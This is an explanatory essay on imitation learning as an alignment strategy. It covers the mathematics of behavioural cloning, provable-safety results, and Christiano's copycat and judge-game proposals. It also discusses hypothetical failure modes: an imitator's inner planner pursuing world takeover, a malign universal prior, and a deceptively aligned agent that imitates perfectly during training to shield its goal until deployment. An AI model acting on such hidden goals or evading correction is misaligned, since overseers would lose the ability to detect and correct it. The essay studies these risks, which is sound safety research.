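# Imitating human demonstrations as an alignment strategy, and whether imitation can produce anything new

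## What it means to train a system by imitation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls the demonstrator the expert, which may be one person, several people or another program. The best-known alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and receives a score. Imitation matters to AI safety because some researchers hoped that a system that only does what a person would do would be about as safe as that person. It also matters to everyday engineering because current language models begin by learning to predict text, much of it written by people.

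### One task, trained two ways

To get a language model to write short stories from one-line premises, a developer could collect a few thousand stories by human authors, pair each with its premise, and train the model to produce what the author wrote. Or the developer could let the model write, show readers two of its stories at a time, ask which they like better, and adjust the model so that stories of the preferred kind become more likely. Unlike the first method, the second doesn't need people who can write stories, only people who can read them.

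Both methods train a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A demonstration is a recorded example of an expert doing the task, such as a premise together with the story an author wrote for it. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains the policy to predict each token of the author's story from the text before it.

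Developers usually start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, and train it further to reproduce chosen example answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) present SFT as behavioural cloning applied to language, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the expert's action.

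Preference training trains a policy, the model that writes the stories, on readers' comparisons of its outputs. Usually the developer first trains a reward model to score stories as readers would, then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to make the policy more likely to write stories that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Comparisons can also come from readership figures instead of a survey. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of similar stories from the Chinese site Douban and counted the story with more readers in each pair as preferred. These made up about 6,000 of its roughly 100,000 pairs; the rest all involved text or judgements from language models.

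In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained one model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning (RL). They took a 72-billion-parameter language model with extra training on story-related text and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Each excerpt came with a background, an outline and character profiles that other AI models had inferred from it. They then trained the fine-tuned model by RL, using a reward model trained on screenwriters' choices between pairs of stories and on pairs where several AI models agreed which story was better. On 300 new prompts, human judges preferred the RL version in 72.4% of comparisons and the fine-tuned version in 17.5%, and called the rest ties.

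That is a large gap, but the winning model is the imitator plus a second stage of training, so the result does not compare imitation with RL as alternatives. The score it was trained to increase was also a rough measure. The reward model agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### What the training objective converges to

Behavioural cloning needs a number that says how badly the policy predicts the demonstrator, and the standard choice is cross-entropy. For a single situation, let p(a) be the share of demonstrators who take action a, and q(a) the probability that the policy gives to it. The cross-entropy is

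H(p, q) = − Σ p(a) log q(a)

with the sum running over all possible actions. For a whole story, training adds up this penalty token by token and averages over the collection. The lower the total, the more probability the policy gave to what people actually wrote.

Suppose that 100 writers all reach the words "By morning she had". Sixty continue with "written", thirty with "burned", and ten slip and put "wrote". No single demonstration contains these percentages, since each writer supplies one word. They emerge only over the collection. Here is how three policies score, using natural logarithms:

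| Next word | Policy that matches the writers | Policy that avoids the slip | Policy that bets on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| written | 60% | 66% | 98% |
| burned | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| wrote | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.898 | 1.042 | 1.854 |

The policy with the better grammar gets the worse score. A policy that gave "wrote" zero probability would score worst of all, because ten writers used the word and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The highest score comes from assigning probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, which match the demonstrators' own frequencies, mistakes included.

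The reason becomes visible once the cross-entropy is split in two. One part is the entropy of the writers' choices, which measures how varied they are and which no amount of training can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Zeng and colleagues point out that minimising the SFT objective has the same solutions as minimising the KL divergence from the expert to the model. For the policy that avoids the slip, this divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.66) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.33) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.01), or about 0.144, which is the gap between 1.042 and 0.898 in the table.

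The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them, so that the policy's probabilities become the weights, halves the result for the same pair to about 0.071. The order that SFT uses heavily penalizes leaving out anything the demonstrators do, so a policy that cannot fit them perfectly tends to spread its probability over everything they might write. The opposite order heavily penalizes output the demonstrators would hardly ever produce, and a policy can do well on it by copying some of their habits and dropping the others. RL recipes for language models commonly use the opposite order as a penalty on drifting away from the fine-tuned model.

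Some developers want a model to copy human mistakes. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of stock control, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on inventory managers' recorded responses so that it could stand in for them. The study kept the full dataset and described the aim as getting the model to "unlearn" robotic precision. For someone who wants good stock control, copying mistakes is a defect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that learners pick up the errors of weak experts, particularly in unusual cases, and they review methods that reduce an expert's influence when the data look unreliable.

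Real training only approaches this optimum. Zeng and colleagues note that nobody can minimise the loss exactly for a neural network, and that they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. The data is also sparse, since a hundred writers almost never reach the same four words in the same story. Most situations occur once or not at all, so the policy has to estimate the frequencies from similar situations. This lets it continue a story nobody has begun before, which a lookup table could not do, and how well it does so depends on which similarities it has learned.

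### Temperature

A trained policy assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a sampler then chooses one. The sampler usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares them, so 0.6 for "written", 0.3 for "burned" and 0.1 for "wrote" become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 78%, 20% and 2%. When T is near zero, the sampler almost always picks "written".

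So a policy that has copied the slip faithfully will make it about a fifth as often as the writers did, with no further training. This works only because the slip was rare. If sixty writers had put "wrote", the same setting would have raised the error to 78%. The setting also makes rare good choices rarer, so a brilliant word that one writer in ten would choose drops to 2%.

### How much of machine learning is imitation

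Few researchers describe their own work as imitation learning, and many of those who do are in robotics. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that the practice is far more common than the label. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the photographs, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. In each case the input serves as the situation and the human's answer is the action. An annotator who keeps mistaking huskies for wolves passes that error on to the system, just as the ten writers passed on theirs.

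Christiano granted that imitation is not always a useful way to think about such systems. But he was interested in control, and in that respect he saw no difference between them and systems that people call imitators. He thought the problem with scaling them up was that they might stop working and be replaced by something else, not that they would become dangerous. He made an exception for RL and game-playing programs, which optimise an objective defined from outside, though even there he pointed to a recent result in which a program played Go by copying experts.

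### Where imitation sits in current language models

The essay predates today's language models, which have made its point much stronger. Developers build a base model by pretraining it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives formulas for both pretraining and SFT, and each adds up the log-probabilities of next tokens. The difference is in the data. Pretraining uses text of every kind, while SFT uses prompts with chosen answers and scores the model on the answers. A base model is therefore also an imitator, but it imitates whoever wrote the text rather than an expert chosen for the job.

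The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a further 100 billion tokens of selected material and a stage for long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and RL. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, including about 47 for the base model. The remaining nine included repeated runs to tune the settings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's post-training recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Next-token prediction takes up most of the training time and data, but days and tokens are a poor guide to how much each stage changes how the finished model behaves.

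The demonstrator is often a machine, which complicates any claim about what "imitation" does in these models. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include synthetic examples with long passages of reasoning, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data from other models among its training material. The training objective is still that of behavioural cloning, but a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's habits, so findings about imitating people may not apply.

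The order of the stages also varies. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL, and finally distillation, in which a model learns from other models' full probabilities as well as their chosen words. For its largest model, *K2-Horizon* (2026) first used RL to train separate specialists in search, tool use and other skills, then merged them into one model and finished with SFT. One version of Olmo 3 skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to RL. The big companies disclose less, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the reasoning of its models to RL. A deployed chatbot is thus the product of several kinds of training, and we can't attribute its successes or failures to imitation without knowing which stage produced them.

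### Three separate questions

Whether imitation is safe depends on what a close copy of human behaviour would do, and on whether training produces a close copy. A policy that takes each action as often as people do in the same situation will lie about as often as they do. The larger worry is that a very capable imitator could threaten humanity with extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments for this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and contend that all six are flawed.

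One question about imitation is whether an imitator can perform better than its demonstrators. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, gives the common answer that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make the weaker claim that imitators are not in general meant to outperform their experts, which describes what designers aim for but doesn't limit what they might get. The temperature example gives some reason to doubt a strict limit, since the sampled policy made fewer slips than the writers it copied.

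Whether imitation can produce anything new depends on what counts as new. New strings of words are easy to produce. A story with twenty points at which the policy has three options can come out in about 3.5 billion ways, nearly all of which no author has written, but a reader might still find every one of them stale. Better performance doesn't bring novelty either. Lowering the temperature cut "wrote" from 10% to 2%, but it also cut "burned" from 30% to 20% and moved every story a little closer to the one most writers would have told.

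## Why copying people was thought to be safe

### The copycat

Christiano described the simplest version of the idea in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a site that hosts writing about AI safety. He imagined a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would have made the same plan. Christiano thought this ruled out most catastrophes, for a reason anyone can understand.

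Christiano then answered some obvious objections, including that a person is never really in the machine's situation. A warehouse worker has hands and a memory of yesterday's delivery, while a robot has a camera and a gripper. He proposed picturing the worker operating the robot by remote control, so that the worker's actions have the same format as the robot's. The worker will still know things that the robot doesn't, but the predictor handles this like any other uncertainty, by estimating what the worker would do from the robot's sensor readings.

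The user may also be bad at the task. Few people, for example, could steer a robot arm joint by joint. In this case, Christiano suggested giving the person an AI that handles basic motions, recording what the two do together, and training the next AI on those records. This slightly changes the promise, because the new AI will do what the person would do with an AI's help rather than alone.

Predicting how someone else would solve a problem also seems a roundabout way to solve it. Christiano replied that the predictor can use any technique that helps. If the user is about to plan a route, a route-planning algorithm is a good way to predict which one they will choose. This makes the copycat more practical, but it also puts a planner inside a system whose appeal was that it only predicts. Several of the objections below are based on this.

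Christiano came to think the copycat was seriously flawed, mainly because it is unclear how a machine should copy a person who can do things it can't. Other researchers kept the safety argument and tried to make it precise.

### Nobody has taken over the world

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, and easy to tell apart from a person. But an advanced imitator is by definition good at imitating people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts disaster, since training pushes only towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human's. They want regulators to treat imitators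 more lightly than RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible and which they think should be restricted.

After Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, one commenter agreed that imitators were probably safe but called the paper's argument weak. He wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from this what people would do if they could. His own reason was that imitation was unlikely to give imitators godlike powers.

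Someone replied that most people don't want that much power. A person with $10 million has little reason to risk it for $10 trillion, and a ruler who wants praise needs living subjects. People also gain power gradually, so a sudden rise would mean the imitation had failed. The commenter still said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

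His objection is weaker than it first appears, because behavioural cloning copies failures too. An imitator of ambitious but unsuccessful people should be ambitious and unsuccessful. A problem arises if the imitator has opportunities that its demonstrators lacked, for example because it runs a thousand times faster or in a million copies. No demonstration shows what a person does in that position, so the system has to extrapolate, and we can't learn how from the historical record. The part of the argument about extinction is stronger, because it depends on what people want, not on what they have managed to do.

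### A guarantee with a human on call

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proved a version of the claim that copying people is safe. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the world restarts, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. This proof does not need that assumption. It also has no separate training and deployment phases. The demonstrator stays available indefinitely, and the imitator hands over decisions when it is unsure.

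The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how plausible it is. Every time the demonstrator acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that predicted the action. Before each decision, it ranks the models by weight and shortlists those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. When the shortlisted models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator.

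Here is how that would work for a travel agent choosing a restaurant, with three models on the shortlist:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian restaurant | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Steakhouse | 30% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Fast food | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | | 30% |

The imitator never chooses fast food by itself, because two of the models say that the agent wouldn't.

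If the correct model is on the shortlist, the imitator's own probability for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's. Counting the times when the demonstrator steps in, an action can become more likely than it would have been by a factor of at most 1 + θ, where θ is the chance of asking. Over one decision that hardly matters. Over thousands the factors multiply, so a useful guarantee also needs the questions to become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is on average no more than

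s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the correct model. They also prove that the correct model stays on the shortlist forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.

Their main theorem concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that some disaster happens within t steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the disaster happens while the correct model has stayed on the shortlist is at most

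s t² / [log Y − 3 log log(1 + Y^(1/3))]³, where Y = s t² / 27p

As p approaches zero, so does this bound, though very slowly.

An experiment tested the method on a simulated travel agent with three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the agent. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. Clients wanted a recommendation on roughly three steps in eight, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, so it handled about 96% of requests alone.

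The formula allows for far more risk than the simulation showed. With the simulation's settings (17 actions, an α of 10⁻¹⁴ and 531,441 models, assuming all start with equal weight), s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That is so large that the theorem gives no useful limit on a disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a trillion runs. The theorem still supports the copycat's promise for things the demonstrator would never do. In that case p is zero, so the bound is zero, and the only remaining risk is that the correct model drops off the shortlist, which in this example has a probability of at most about one in 190 million.

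The theorem holds only if the list includes the correct model of the demonstrator from the start. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. Finally, the world has to respond to an action the same way whether a person or a machine takes it, which isn't the case if clients are ruder to machines.

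Even if all of that held, nobody could run the method on a realistic task. A list long enough to include a good model of a person, such as every program that runs within some time limit, is too long to search, and the limit on questions grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. Ordinary training produces one neural network, not a ranked list. Developers can train several networks and call a human when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a similar approach made an imitator more robust, but their theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover the KL penalty commonly used in RL recipes, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) found unreliable.

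### A goal inside the predictor

Without a usable theorem, the case for safety depends on whether ordinary training would produce a faithful imitator. Cohen and Hutter collected the six arguments that it would not, mostly from blog posts and forum discussions, and rewrote them as numbered premises. In most of these arguments, part of the imitator ends up pursuing its own goal.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument about an "attention director" in 2008. An imitator has to predict what people will do. Predicting them well sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, just as a detective has to decide which lead to follow. The attention director is the part of the system that makes these decisions, and its goal is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of humanity and all its resources, so the attention director will recognise this and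 try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter dispute the last two steps. The attention director's goal is to get the next prediction right, and the computation ends a moment later, so world domination wouldn't help as it might with a long-term goal. Their main reply is that the attention director would not expect its choices to affect the outside world. To pursue a goal, it needs some model of what its choices lead to. In a simple model, they affect only the rest of the computation. In a more complicated one, they also affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. Everything the attention director has experienced fits the simple model, so Occam's razor favours it. A computation might in principle influence the world before it finishes, say by making the hardware misbehave, but an attention director with the simple model has no reason to try this for the first time.

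An obvious objection is that a system that predicts people well must know a lot about Earth, which contains the computer the system runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that to choose between actions, the attention director must also work out what would follow from the ones it doesn't take. Those actions never happen on the real Earth, so something has to connect each imagined choice to the state of that particular computer, and this always adds complexity.

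It probably does, but they don't show how much. An imitator that has learned from millions of pages about computers, neural networks and hacking already has most of what the complicated model needs. The point about short-term goals seems stronger to me than the point about complexity, because it applies even if the attention director knows exactly where it is.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2023 tweet, saying that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain a component that does such reasoning, and that controlling humanity might turn out to serve that component's own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes in a goal, a list of actions and a model of the world, and returns a plan. If the plan is to order parts by email, no parts arrive until something sends the emails. The imitator uses the routine to work out what a person would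 do, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain why it would carry out some other plan.

### The Cartesian demon

Christiano's own argument, from 2016, is the strangest. It concerns an ideal predictor that uses every computer program that could have produced its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. Theorists call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and that intelligent life may evolve there.

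One of these civilisations might work out that a predictor somewhere is treating its universe as a hypothesis. It could then make its universe output the data the predictor is trying to explain, here a record of human behaviour, so that the predictor comes to trust that hypothesis. At some important moment, the civilisation could output a "human action" that no human would take, chosen to bring about an AI that serves its own interests. The name comes from Descartes, who worried that a demon might be feeding him false experiences.

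Cohen and Hutter accept that this is a coherent explanation of the data, but they think a simpler one is better. The civilisation has to pick which data to imitate, presumably by sampling from worlds where important decisions depend on predictions. A program could sample from those worlds directly, without evolving a civilisation first. Both programs then have to specify which data on Earth to output, and the civilisation doesn't make that step any simpler.

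*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (Cohen, 2021) had added that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see what their universe outputs, so they could only guess how to influence it, and intelligence doesn't help with a pure guess. Christiano replied in the comments that a short program is unlikely to read its output from one particular camera on Earth, and the guess only has to be more likely than that. The program is more likely to read from something conspicuous, like the highest-energy events in the universe, and an advanced civilisation could write messages there and in many other places at once.

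Cohen then estimated how many bits of information each explanation needs, with each extra bit halving an explanation's weight. His guesses add up to 96 bits for the civilisation and 30 for the direct program. Christiano objected to the comparison, and the two never agreed on the numbers. He argued that if a short program can search many universes for important predictions, an even shorter one can probably search them for messages that somebody wanted it to find.

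Others have since taken intermediate positions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* withdraws an earlier dismissal, on the grounds that the ideal predictor assigns a low probability to running on a computer, and therefore to its data coming from a device on an inhabited planet. A civilisation that targets decision-makers would explain why the data come from such a device. But the post also lists many obstacles, including that the civilisation's universe has to be simple, life has to evolve there fairly early, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes. Its guess is that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that no program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants can't exactly simulate anyone who uses it.

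That also limits how much the argument shows about real systems. A neural network doesn't weigh every possible program, and according to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks only that the argument might apply to the AI people will actually build. I treat it as a problem for the theory of ideal prediction and as weak evidence about language models.

### Planning better than a person would

The machine learning researcher David Krueger raised a more practical worry. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them should learn something like their planning process, but not exactly the right one. It might therefore learn a planner whose goals differ from ours, which could be dangerous. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) gives the example of a person who plans only some way ahead, or who cares about an outcome only up to a point. The imitator might learn to plan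 without learning the limit. Krueger was far from certain about this, and noted that small mistakes might be harmless and that designers could choose models that are bad at planning.

Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would". If some of the recorded human actions fit the simpler description, the imitator will do whatever best achieves X in similar situations. For most goals, that involves taking control of humanity.

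They reject the claim that human actions would fit the simpler description. If the best way to achieve a goal is to take over the world first, nobody has ever done it the best way. Even people who work obsessively hard, like the engineers who keep making chips smaller, are easy to tell apart from perfect planners. They also doubt that the imitator would switch between descriptions. A predictor has to explain all of its data, and it would be odd to conclude that people act like perfect planners in three special situations and like people everywhere else. If the correct explanation is only a small edit away from the wrong one, a good learning algorithm should make the edit.

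This reply answers the restated argument better than the original. Krueger claimed that the imitator would get the planning process slightly wrong, which doesn't require any human to have behaved optimally. When he met a similar reply in the discussion under the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, he called it "a very good argument" but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He suggested that neural networks may learn in a series of "aha" moments. A network might discover planning first and the human limits on planning later, and it would be dangerous in between.

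The danger during that period depends on what the network can do. During ordinary behavioural cloning, nobody carries out the network's predictions. A half-trained planner would be a threat if someone deployed it, or if the demonstrations rarely showed the limits it hadn't learned. The second possibility worries me more, because more training on the same demonstrations wouldn't fix it.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined another way an imitator could stop acting like an ordinary person. In a 2022 short story, an AI comes to see its recent actions as the start of a story about a superintelligence, and continues it. Branwen offered this as a possibility worth discussing, not as a forecast. Cohen and Hutter reply that, unless someone deliberately starts such a story, the most likely explanation of text by humans is that humans wrote it. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human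 author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the plans they invent for their characters wouldn't work in reality.

### Imitating only until deployment

The last of the six arguments comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on what they called deceptive alignment. It applies to neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. After each example, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the human's action more probable.

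A network could do well in training by working out how a person would behave and outputting that. Another network that does equally well might contain an agent with its own goal. This agent knows that it is part of a computer program, that training changes the program whenever its predictions are poor, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment. It therefore has a reason to imitate perfectly during training, because this protects its parameters, and with them its goal, until it is free to act. Since both networks make the same predictions in training, the training data can't be used to distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues said only that training might produce the second kind.

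Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning. They think people have been too quick to apply the paper's conclusions to imitation.

Another objection concerns the agent's beliefs. A component of a network is useful for imitation only if it helps with the current prediction. It doesn't need to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment, or to have any view about which part of the world is "itself". Current planning algorithms work without such a view. An agent that happened to hold all the beliefs in the story would be more complicated than the story suggests.

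Their other reply is that the agent couldn't protect itself. Another component of the network has to predict the human, and all the agent does during training is approve that component's output every time. "A rock could do that", they write. Gradient descent should therefore replace the agent with something that always approves, or put the agent's parameters to better use. Since the agent has only one acceptable choice at each step, it also can't steer how training changes it.

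A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* described how such an agent might survive training. If it behaves well because it understands the training process, its behaviour doesn't depend on its goal, so training would make it smarter without changing the goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that the whole agent is still unnecessary, so the pressure to remove it remains.

They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It is harder to make if the agent and the predictor share parameters, because training can't then remove one without affecting the other. They compare this case to a network that learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the musicians on recordings. If it were then trained only on pictures, it would gradually lose the ability to identify musicians. I find this plausible for an agent that does nothing useful. But the knowledge and planning skills that a schemer needs are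 also useful for predicting people, so training would keep those. It should gradually remove the habit of using them for something else, but we would need experiments to find out how quickly.

### When the person isn't safe to copy

All six arguments are about imitators that stop behaving like people. An accurate imitator can also be dangerous if the people it copies would behave badly in its position, as they might in extreme or unusual circumstances. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety, made this point about *Just Imitate Humans?*, which proposed recording groups of people at a computer and running many fast copies of them to prevent others from building dangerous AI.

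The copies in that proposal would be in very unusual circumstances. Wei Dai asked what a copy would do if it realised that its childhood memories were made up, and whether copies in charge of other copies might develop ambitions to reshape the world. The reply was that strange things might happen, but copies of well-adjusted people wouldn't kill everyone. It is reasonable to bet on that, but the reply is less reassuring about fraud, cruelty or the abuse of power, which well-adjusted people have often gone along with when their circumstances changed.

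Asking a human for help doesn't solve this. Cohen and colleagues' theorem limits how much more likely a disaster becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator, so it offers little protection against a disaster the demonstrator would probably have caused anyway. When an emergency is new to all the models, the imitator will tend to hand the decision to the person on call, who may never have faced one like it either.

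## What goes wrong when the system cannot do what the human does

The arguments for imitation so far mostly assume that the machine can do what the person does. Real machines have different bodies, senses and skills from people, which was Christiano's main objection to the copycat.

### Stacking blocks

In his example on Arbital, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't stack that fast. It can either take ten seconds to stack the blocks or knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

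Anyone who wants stacked blocks would choose the slow robot, but the usual measures of imitation favour the one that always fails:

| | Always fails | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person in a given trial | 5% | 0% |
| KL divergence from robot to human | ln 20, about 3.0 | infinite |
| KL divergence from human to robot | infinite | infinite |

The human fails with probability 0.05, so if the robot always fails, the divergence from robot to human is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the formula divides by the human probability of a slow stack, which is zero. Behavioural cloning minimises the divergence from human to robot instead. This is infinite for every policy because the robot never produces the fast stack that makes up 95% of the demonstrations,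 so behavioural cloning can't rank the robot's options.

Removing the infinities doesn't help much. Suppose the person stacked slowly once in 10,000 trials. The divergence from robot to human would then be lowest for a robot that copied the person's ratio of slow stacks to collapses, which is 1 to 500, so it would fail 99.8% of the time. Or suppose the robot could manage a fast stack by luck once in 1,000 trials. The divergence from human to robot, which behavioural cloning uses, would then be lowest for a robot that stacked fast whenever it got lucky and failed in every other trial. A judge who tries to tell the two apart also gives the robot an incentive to fail, because a slow stack always identifies the robot, while a collapse might be the person's.

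When the robot can't do what the person does, we want it to do something the person never does. A guarantee that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do would therefore rule out the only useful option. Christiano concluded that we have no such guarantee and "don't even want" one. The robot's behaviour depends on how its training approximates behaviour it can't reproduce.

A designer could fix the example by ignoring speed when comparing the robot with the person. But the designer would then have to know that speed doesn't matter and that a standing pile does, and imitation was attractive partly because nobody had to spell out the goal. Christiano's fallback was to maximise a score, either for the outcome or for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He thought this was sensible, but he kept looking for a way to repair imitation because he wanted to avoid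 some of the problems of maximisation.

Machine learning researchers call this mismatch misspecification. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from errors caused by too little data or an imperfect search for the best policy, and note that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. For example, a driverless car may miss hand gestures that a human driver would recognise at a junction. A mismatch can remain even when the person demonstrates the task by operating the robot remotely, because parts wear out and two robots of the same model differ slightly.

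A partial ability can also be useless. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there. Another robot can bring a peg close to a hole but can't insert it, because it has no sense of touch. Either robot might copy many of the expert's movements and still never complete the task.

### Meeting halfway

If the robot can't stack blocks the way the person does, the person can stack them the way the robot does. Christiano turned this idea into a game with three players in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh is a human who knows how to do the task. Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that acts as the judge. Each round goes as follows:

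1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which of them came from Hugh.
3. Training rewards Eva for guessing correctly and Arthur for passing as Hugh.
4. Hugh works out what gave him away and changes his method to look more like Arthur, but he must still complete the task.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon learn that fast stacks come from Hugh, so Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Eva could then identify Arthur by his collapses, because Hugh always completes the task. Once Arthur switched to slow stacking, Eva could only guess which of them she was watching.

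Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example of ordinary imitation going wrong for a similar reason. In a video game, the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. A judge may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI player then keeps trying to collect stars and scores few points, although it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano proposes that the human stop collecting stars and that the judge be retrained.

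The game stops when one of the players is stuck. If Eva is stuck, Arthur has learned the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so she would have noticed if Arthur failed. If Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh, the training has failed.

Arthur can therefore learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. A task is outside the intersection if Eva can sort all the ways of doing it into two groups, one with no method Hugh can learn and the other with no method Arthur can learn. This can happen even when both players can do the task. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities doesn't include moving at all.

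Christiano saw a safety advantage in this. Arthur and Eva only try to win a guessing game, while Hugh alone chooses actions for their effects on the world. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, Eva will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will lose the round.

The intersection depends on how good a judge Eva is, though, and a better judge isn't always an improvement. If Eva is weak, she accepts shoddy work from Arthur. If she is very sharp, she might recognise the robot by a tremor in its gripper that it can't hide and Hugh can't fake. The intersection would then be empty, even though both can stack blocks slowly. Christiano noted that experiments with similar adversarial training had already shown the need to keep the judge and the imitator roughly matched in ability. Hugh also has to understand what Eva has learned, which might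 require AI help. Because playing every round with a human is slow, Christiano suggested involving Hugh in only a small sample of decisions.

He also pointed out that researchers already choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can copy. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) shows with simulated robots that adapting the demonstrator can help. The experiment trained expert programs that had access to the exact state of the simulation, then trained learners to copy them using only the last few observations. The learners had to walk with slightly unreliable motors. They did best when they copied an expert that had practised with even less reliable motors, rather than one that had practised with motors like their own. The advantage was substantial for a humanoid and modest for a dog. An expert used to bad motors probably relies less on fine details, which the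 learner doesn't have.

### How small errors compound

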